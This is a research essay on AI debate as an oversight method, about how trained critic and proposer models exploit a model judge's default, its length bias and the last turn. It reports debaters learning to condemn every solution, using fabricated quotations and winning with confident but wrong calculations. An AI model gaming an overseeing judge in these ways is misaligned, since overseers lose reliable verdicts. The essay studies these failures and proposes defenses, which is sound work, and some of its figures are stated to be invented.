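The Gemini judge drifted towards acceptance when only a proposer was training against it, and towards rejection when a critic could write as much as it liked. The simplest account of the default, a fixed presumption against proposals, can't explain both results. The judge could apparently be persuaded of either verdict, and training seems to have determined which one the debaters pursued. A presumption might still make rejection easier to obtain, but neither experiment measured that.

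### Picking the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, approximated the pressure that training puts on a judge by generating many arguments and keeping the most persuasive. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker Qwen model scored how likely each solution was to be right, with and without the arguments. The questions covered programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles, and the group chose ones that Sonnet usually got wrong.

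When there was no critic, picking the judge's favourite from a larger pool of programming solutions made the proposer win more often but made its solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Replacing an ordinary critique with the most damaging of ten made almost no difference for programming, puzzles or formal proofs. A right of reply helped with programming and puzzles but did harm with formal proofs.

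The test was poorly suited to detecting exploitation, so this apparently encouraging result is weak evidence against it. Arcadia Alignment measured whether the top-ranked solution was correct. An objection that lowers every solution's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, so this measure wouldn't detect it even if the judge had begun to reject everything. The group also warns that its method can't show habits spreading from one question to another, and that training might select tricks that work on a judge for any question. A stock appeal to the burden of proof would be one such trick.

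In one pair of critiques, a specific but incorrect number persuaded this judge far more than vague doubt did. Both critiques were of a program that used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. In the weaker one, the critic called the formula "almost certainly wrong" but failed to find a case where it broke down, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In the stronger one, the critic took a small case, in which the walker starts between two points and must visit both, and calculated that this takes 4 steps on average, where the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The true average is 5, so the critic was right to reject the formula but had miscalculated, and the judge apparently hadn't checked the calculation.

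This work is somewhat at odds with the Gemini experiment, where critics that didn't train alongside the proposer gave no improvement over having no critic. The most likely reason is that a proposer trained for many steps can learn to get around a fixed critic, whereas picking the best of twenty solutions gives it no chance to learn.

### Debaters who know what the judge thinks

A debater may not need training to appeal to a judge's views if it is told what they are. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept the 145 on which the models answered consistently. Before each debate, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, then let the model choose which side to defend. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might read that its judge believed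 in vigilante justice.

All four models switched sides far more often when they had read such a description of the judge. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't have the described persona and had instructions to stay objective, so the experiment doesn't show that switching helps models win. Switching may even hurt their chances, because the models won more often when they argued for the position they had originally said they believed.

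Letting debaters choose their sides could cause a problem if they can read the presumption in their instructions. Two models that know the judge is sceptical of new research might both argue against funding it, leaving nobody to argue for it. Assigning the roles, as the proposer-critic format does, avoids this.

In debates where the speakers took turns, the judge in this study gave the same verdict on a question about 86% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts, though on some questions one side may have had the better case. A judge this hard to persuade gives debaters less to exploit, but a proposer is also unlikely to overcome a presumption that the judge already holds.

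### Length, tone and the last word

Critics have other ways to win, and the experiments give better evidence for some of those, most clearly length, than for the default. Word limits stopped the Gemini critic from dominating, even though an appeal to the burden of proof takes only one short sentence and would fit within the 50-word limit. For mathematics and that particular judge, this is fairly strong evidence that the default alone was not enough to defeat a proposal. However, the judge could check the solutions and had been warned about the critic.

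Speaking last also matters. The Qwen critic saved its attack for its final turn, and a right of reply helped the weakened Gemini judge. In the study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in all but one pairing of models. Evidence from untrained debaters is less consistent. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rounds left the judge's accuracy essentially unchanged. This is consistent with speaking last becoming valuable only once a critic has learned to hold back an argument.

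Tone is harder to separate from content. The sentence that called a solution insufficient as a proof also condemned it in emotional terms, and a judge could have responded to the objection or to the tone. Capitals and bold type appeared alongside fabricated quotations. None of the experimenters tried rewriting a successful critique in a calm tone with the same objection, which would have been an easy test.

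Stronger judges should help with some of these weaknesses more than others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight model judges on one dataset. Its measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 for a very small Qwen model to about 0.13 for MiniMax models. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. So if critics win through length or position, a better judge partly fixes the problem. But it may not fix a default that comes from the instructions, because a more capable judge may just follow them more faithfully. A panel of different models might not help either, because the same comparison found that mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent while they shared a prompt.

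The stronger judge's slower decline in the Qwen experiment is therefore hard to interpret. Strong language may have influenced this judge less, or the judge may have determined on its own that the solutions were right, so it didn't need a default.

That second possibility is a problem for all the training results, since they come from mathematics. A judge who can work out the answer doesn't need a default for who loses when the answer is unknown. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect where no objective answer is available. The default should also matter more there, but this is a prediction from the arithmetic of burdens, and nobody has observed it in training.

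### How to test the default on its own

The experimenters varied the judge's strength, the number of turns, the critic's instructions and the length of its speeches. None of them kept these fixed and changed only what the judge should do when in doubt. That experiment would need claims that nobody can check during the debate but whose outcomes the experimenters know or will soon learn. Unpublished research projects would work, as would forecasts about results that came out after the models' training data ends.

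Every judge would see the same claims, payoffs and limits on length and turns. One version of the instructions would read "accept unless refuted", another "reject unless supported", and a third would specify no default. The experimenters would train a separate critic under each. Ideally, the proposals would stay fixed while each critic trains, so that they can't cause a change in the rejection rate. *Can we trust the judge?* describes a similar setup, in which one debater trains against an opponent whose behaviour stays the same.

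After training, each critic argues before the judges it didn't train with. A critic that has learned to exploit "reject unless supported" should lose most of its advantage before a judge who accepts claims unless they are refuted, while one that has learned to write impressively should keep its advantage before both kinds of judge. The figures below are invented and show the share of true claims that the judge rejects.

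| Critic | Judge told "accept unless refuted" | Judge told "reject unless supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 40% |
| Trained under "reject unless supported", exploits the default | 22% | 70% |
| Trained under "reject unless supported", exploits length or tone | 50% | 70% |

The top row is needed because the instructions will change the verdicts even if the critic has learned nothing. The 20-point gap in that row is the direct effect of the default. In the middle row the gap grows to 48 points, and the extra 28 come from the critic learning to exploit the default. In the bottom row training raises refusals by about 30 points with either judge, so the default did not cause the increase. The critics trained without a stated default would show which of the two rules the judge follows when its instructions state neither.

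Refusals of true claims aren't enough to show what has happened to the judge. A judge may refuse more of them because it has become stricter or because it can no longer tell true claims from false ones. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling debate judges with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates the two. It uses the share of true claims the judge accepts, H, and the share of false claims the judge accepts, F:

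ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

strictness: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones before the critic trains, which gives an ability of 1.68 and a strictness of 0. Afterwards it accepts only 50% of true claims. If it now accepts 5% of false ones, its ability barely changes, to 1.64, but its strictness rises to 0.82, so the critic has moved the judge's threshold. If it still accepts 20% of false ones, its ability halves to 0.84, so the critic has mostly confused it.

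The experiment would need about 400 true claims per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in how often two judges refuse true claims, by a common rule of thumb. If one claim in five turns out to be true, that means collecting about 2,000 claims, which all the judges can share. Computing would cost less than collecting the claims. Wells and colleagues paid roughly $250 for a run of 100 training steps with their small models, so three sets of instructions with three runs each would cost a little over $2,000, though larger models would cost far more.

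The experimenters could run a much less expensive version without training any debaters. They could take finished debates, add the sentence "Nobody has shown that this works" to half of them, and measure how far the verdicts move under each set of instructions. If the sentence has no effect on any judge, critics are unlikely to learn it. If it moves only the judges told to reject unsupported claims, training would probably lead critics to use it.

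Even the full experiment would leave a gap, because it could only test claims that somebody settles within a reasonable time. Claims that resolve in a year may come with more evidence, and give critics more to attack, than a plan for AI systems that nobody has built. By the earlier arithmetic, critics gain least from searching for real flaws in speculative claims like that plan.

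## How could the burden be set so that speculative claims get a fair hearing?

Nobody has run the experiment that would show whether critics learn to exploit a judge's default, but anyone who uses debate to choose research directions must still give the judge one. Several changes to the rules could make that default less harmful to speculative claims. Researchers have tested parts of most of these changes, but nearly always on checkable claims. Each change also gives the debaters something new to exploit.

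### Making the critic defend an alternative

In the funding case, the critic can ask the judge to refuse without saying what should happen to the 10 units. A comparative rule would make the critic name another use for the money and defend it. Suppose the critic names the monitoring project, which has an average net gain of 3.5 units. If the speculative direction has a chance of success p, it is the better use when 100p − 10 is more than 3.5, so p must be above 0.135. Naming an alternative lets the critic raise the threshold from 0.10 to 0.135. Arguing that "nobody has shown that this works" wouldn't be enough to win the comparison, because the judge would also need to know what each project would return.

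Models can make some comparisons of this kind. The trained system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* picked the better of two published ideas 77% of the time. On 45 harder pairs it was right 64.4% of the time, while majority votes among five human experts were right 48.9% of the time. The system's answer counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the order of the two ideas was swapped, and a comparative debate could use the same check. But the two ideas in a pair always had the same goal and benchmarks, whereas a monitoring tool and a ten-year research direction have no common benchmark.

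Comparison doesn't stop a model from fooling the judge, either. In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, and the model learned to exploit them faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one beside it less convincing. No critic took part, so the experiment is only weak evidence about a debate between two defenders.

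Debates between two defenders have worked when the debaters had a reason to answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two debaters defended rival answers about a short story that the judge could read only in quotations, and training them to win made the judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues tried letting each debater propose its own solution but soon abandoned this, because debaters had no incentive to engage with each other if the judge assessed each one only on its final answer. A comparative rule should therefore reward a debater for showing that its project is a better use of the money than its rival's.

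In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study how a judge should set the rule for picking a winner when two agents argue for different courses of action. They describe the usual hope that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. That is doubtful here, because the monitoring project can produce evidence much sooner even though it is the worse investment.

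The critic will also look for the rival project that best suits their argument, perhaps an imaginary one with a guaranteed return of 200 units. The rival should therefore be a real option that the funder could pay for, and its defender should have to answer the same questions as the proposer. The judge also needs the option of funding neither project, because otherwise the better of two bad projects will win.

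### Running the debate again with the presumption reversed

A funder can hold the debate twice to find out whether the default decided the case. In the first run, the 10 units stay unspent unless the judge approves the grant, and in the second, the payment goes out unless the judge stops it. The evidence and payoffs are the same, so a judge who puts the chance of success at 0.2 and uses a threshold of 0.10 should fund the direction both times. If the judge neither approves the grant in the first run nor stops the payment in the second, the default decided the verdict.

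Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used this method on moral dilemmas in *OMIT the Action*. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer and a friend can put it down humanely. The friend waits for the driver's instruction in one version, and will go ahead unless the driver objects in the other. A model that recommends that the driver do nothing in both versions leaves the deer suffering in the first and dead in the second, so it must be favouring inaction rather than either outcome.

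Eight models were each posed 218 dilemmas twice, and they chose inaction both times in 6% to 55% of cases. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it showed the opposite bias in 23% of cases, choosing to intervene both times. These models are old or small by current standards. Lee and colleagues also picked dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree, which raised the average rate of choosing inaction both times from about 17% in a random sample to about 30%.

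Telling the judge to imagine the reverse debate would take less work than holding it, but when Lee and colleagues tried this, the average rate of double inaction went up. It also went up when they asked models to argue against their own first answer. They suspect that a model that starts out favoring inaction then produces reasons for it. Asking for the relevant moral principle before the answer worked better, although some models then intervened both times more often. For a funding judge, the equivalent would be to state the threshold and the reason for it before voting.

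The two runs should differ in what happens to the money, not in whether the statement contains "not". Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that somebody "should" take an action and, separately, that the person "should not". Four small models rejected the first statement 76% of the time and the second 77%, so they seem to have had a presumption against whichever statement they were given. Most commercial models were more consistent. Part of the effect came from forcing a yes or no, because human readers found that many answers were really hedges or abstentions. The judge in a reversed run should therefore be free to answer "undecided".

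A verdict can also change by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared the same two answers repeatedly, and its verdicts flipped at rates between 0% and 46% depending on the question. One run under each default is therefore weak evidence that the default changed the verdict. If the judge votes 20 times under each default and funds the proposal 4 times under one and 15 times under the other, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

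Proposers can exploit reversed runs if a changed verdict earns them a second hearing or a small grant. A proposer with a weak case will then try to confuse the judge, since an unstable verdict is better for them than a refusal. Debaters might also work out which run they are in and argue differently. The funder can avoid both problems by using reversed runs only to audit the judge and keeping the results out of the debaters' rewards.

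### Asking for a probability and scoring it later

A vote to fund or refuse combines the judge's belief with its standard of proof. The judge could instead report only a probability, and the funder could apply the threshold for funding. An instruction to be sceptical might still lower the reported probability, but it could no longer raise the threshold without anyone noticing.

The funder can then compare the judge's probabilities with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If one direction in five works, a judge who always answers 0.2 will average 0.16. A judge who always answers 0.05 will average about 0.18, so excessive caution worsens the judge's score.

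Models already forecast the results of short experiments well enough to be useful. Bansal and colleagues calculate, under a simple statistical model, that the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. They found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, which is reassuring if the same model will both propose ideas and judge them. But forecast quality varied a lot by task. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, so accurate forecasts in one field don't guarantee accurate forecasts in another.

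Access to past results can matter more than the choice of model. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of experiments it hadn't seen. When it could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the average correlation between its ranking of the results and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test with records only from other settings, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records beat the strongest without them.

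Records can also mislead. Changes based on Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple formula that averages the results of similar experiments predicted that one such change would help Nanochat, a small language model. The change harmed Nanochat, which already used Muon. Claude Opus 5 predicted the harm almost exactly without any records. A critic who cites the failure rate of similar research directions uses much the same formula, and the proposer should be able to reply that this direction differs in a relevant way.

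A forecasting judge should also have to beat a simple rule. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models' forecasts of 1,173 experiments with those of a forecaster who always repeats the best score so far. In the funding case, the simple rule is to answer 0.2 every time, so a judge whose average squared error isn't below 0.16 adds nothing to the base rate.

Scoring has a serious gap because the funder normally learns nothing about the directions it refuses. The funder could close this gap by funding a random one in twenty of them. If the judge gave these directions a 5% chance of success and was right, the funder would lose an average of 5 units on each one it funds to check the judge.

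Proposers will respond by defining success so loosely that they can hardly fail, such as by publishing a paper. The funder therefore has to set the definition of success before the debate. For claims that take ten years to check, the funder can only score the judge on claims that can be checked sooner and hope that its skill carries over.

Debaters can also exploit whoever states the probability. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents in prover-estimator games, where one side tries to show that the other's probabilities are wrong. The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. In theory the game has a good equilibrium, but training did not reliably reach it.

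### A light burden for a pilot and a heavier one for full funding

Suppose the judge puts the chance of success at 0.08, below the threshold of 0.10. Funding the direction would gain 90 units with probability 0.08 and lose 10 with probability 0.92, for an average of 7.2 − 9.2 = −2 units. The judge should refuse to fund it outright.

Now suppose a pilot costs 1 unit. It comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the direction works and 0.1 if it doesn't. The overall chance of a positive result is

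0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.14.

A positive result raises the chance that the direction works to 0.048 / 0.14, or about 0.34. Full funding is then worth about 34.3 − 10 = 24.3 units. A negative result lowers the chance to about 0.04, so the judge refuses full funding. The whole plan is worth 0.14 × 24.3 − 1, or about +2.4 units, whereas full funding without the option to stop would have an expected loss.

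| Judge's prior | Fund at once | Run the pilot first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −8 | −0.9 | Refuse |
| 0.08 | −2 | +2.4 | Pilot |
| 0.15 | +5 | +6.25 | Pilot |
| 0.20 | +10 | +9 | Fund at once |

This pilot is worth running for any prior between about 0.04 and 0.18. At 0.20 it wastes money, because a negative result would lower the probability only to 0.10, which is exactly the threshold, and the judge would have no clear reason to refuse. Requiring a pilot from every proposer would therefore also be a mistake.

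The proposer has a light burden of production to earn the pilot. They must describe a test that would probably come out differently if the direction were a failure, and give some reason to think the chance of success is above 4%. The pilot's result must then meet a heavier burden to justify full funding. Courts do something similar with what Demougin and Fluet call a "primary burden", which requires plaintiffs to produce at least limited evidence to have a chance of winning.

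The judge should announce before the pilot which result would earn the 10 units. Demougin and Fluet favour such announcements partly because general rules about the burden of proof cover large classes of cases and can't account for details that only the court knows. An announcement also prevents the critic from asking for a better result after seeing the pilot's.

The case for staging rests on arithmetic rather than trials with AI debaters, and it depends on the pilot rarely succeeding when the direction doesn't work. A proposer would prefer a pilot that nearly always succeeds. If the pilot came out positive with probability 0.4 even when the direction didn't work, a positive result would still raise the judge's probability to about 0.115, which is enough for funding, but the whole plan would lose 0.36 units on average. The judge therefore needs to know how often the pilot would succeed by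 mistake, and the critic has good reason to investigate that. Models could also flood the funder with requests for pilots, and at a prior of 0.02, each pilot loses almost one unit.

Staging helps least with methods for AI systems that nobody has built. A pilot on today's systems might succeed with probability 0.6 if the method will work on future ones and 0.5 if it won't. A positive result would then raise the judge's probability that the method will work from 0.08 to only 0.094. The judge would refuse either way, so the pilot would be pointless.

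### Penalties and testable objections

The experimenters who trained the Qwen debaters suggested two fixes after their critic learned to condemn every solution. One is a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The other is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time, which would remove the critic's advantage of speaking last. The experimenters weren't sure whether these fixes would make the protocol robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

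Someone has to decide which critiques are spurious before they can be penalized. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a system for writing and checking proofs, notes that a checker could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the flaws. It therefore trains a second checker to judge whether the flaws exist and justify the mark, and makes that judgment part of the first checker's reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the idea to images. Its checker did substantially better when it drew a box around the faulty area instead of describing the fault in words, though the paper also changed how it combined the rewards. The equivalent for a research proposal would be to make the critic quote the exact claim it disputes.

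Rewarding the critic for persuading the judge of the truth is less promising. Kenton and colleagues tried it with mathematics problems whose answers they knew. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. When they instead based the reward on the critic's own verdict on each solution, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. In other preliminary runs they allowed draws, which could be used for unsettled cases, but the results were no better than without a critic.

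Penalties for spurious objections could easily go too far when claims are speculative. Suppose a stock objection raises the chance of rejection by 10 percentage points and the second checker catches it half the time. A penalty of 0.2 is then enough to cancel the critic's expected gain. But a critic may honestly have reason to think a method will fail on more capable systems without being able to prove it. If the checker treats that objection as spurious half the time, the same penalty will deter the critic from raising it. This will shift the burden of production to the critic, and proposers will learn to call every objection spurious.

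A milder rule would require the critic to name evidence that would change the verdict and that somebody could obtain for a stated sum. If the critic names a pilot on a larger model, the judge can consider that pilot. If the critic can name nothing short of finished research, the objection is no reason to refuse this direction in particular. A clever critic will name evidence that is affordable but very unlikely to appear even if the direction works, so the proposer needs a chance to dispute the test.

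Elasky and colleagues suggest running an inexpensive check before relying on critics. The developer measures whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge tests the critic's claims or merely repeats them. The researchers hope critics could expose a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal or a confound in an experiment, but they tested them only on code and logic puzzles.

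Simultaneous final statements are easy to adopt, and the debaters in the 2024 short-story experiment already spoke at the same time. But neither side could answer a new claim made in the other's final statement, so the judge would also have to enforce policy debate's ban on new arguments in closing speeches.

### Promises too large to refute

The strongest objection to all these attempts to help speculative claims is that a low threshold rewards proposers for exaggerating the return they promise, which can go far beyond the 1,000 units considered earlier. If a proposer values preventing a catastrophe at 10 billion units, a one-in-a-billion chance of success is enough to justify spending 10 units, and no critic can show that the chance is lower.

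Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes it rational to act as if God exists. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the finite version to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. In that version, a mugger threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over something small. The victim is almost certain the threat is empty, but the punishment is so large that complying still has the higher expected value.

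One reply is that larger promises are less likely to come true. If a return of 100 units has a probability of 0.2 and a return of 1,000 has a probability of 0.01, the larger promise is worth half as much on average. This reply holds whenever the probability falls by a larger factor than the promised return rises. It probably often does, but this isn't guaranteed, and a proposer will argue that their case is an exception.

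The funder could instead ignore any chance below some cut-off, but it is hard to decide where to put it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) discusses the related problem of an improbable moral theory that determines a decision because the stakes it assigns are enormous. The paper leaves open what counts as a low probability and uses 30% as one illustration. A funder with that cut-off would refuse the original request, at 20%. A cut-off of 1% would allow it but would rule out a hundred independent directions with a 0.9% chance each, although there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them would work. Proposers would also learn to give estimates just above the cut-off.

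*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a more principled alternative, which replaces maximising expected value with a rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level. Refusing the mugger's demand is then permissible, because paying is more likely to leave the victim slightly worse off. But taken alone, the rule doesn't settle the ordinary funding case either. Funding has the better chance of gaining 90 units and refusing has the better chance of losing nothing, so neither dominates. The paper argues that uncertainty about everything else that affects the outcome can settle many such choices in favour of the option with the higher expected value, without requiring anyone to pursue tiny chances of enormous payoffs. A funder would still need to estimate that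 uncertainty, and the debaters could dispute the estimate.

Of the remedies above, staging gives the best protection, because a proposer whose claim nothing could refute can't describe a pilot that might fail. Comparison gives the worst, because the proposer who promises the most wins. However, strictly requiring a pilot would exclude some true claims about future AI systems, including some where the stakes are enormous. The funder could reserve a fixed share of the budget, say 5%, for claims that no pilot can test, and credit each with no more than a set maximum return. That would limit what a mugger could take, but a research direction worth far more than the maximum would have to compete for the same 5% as the others.
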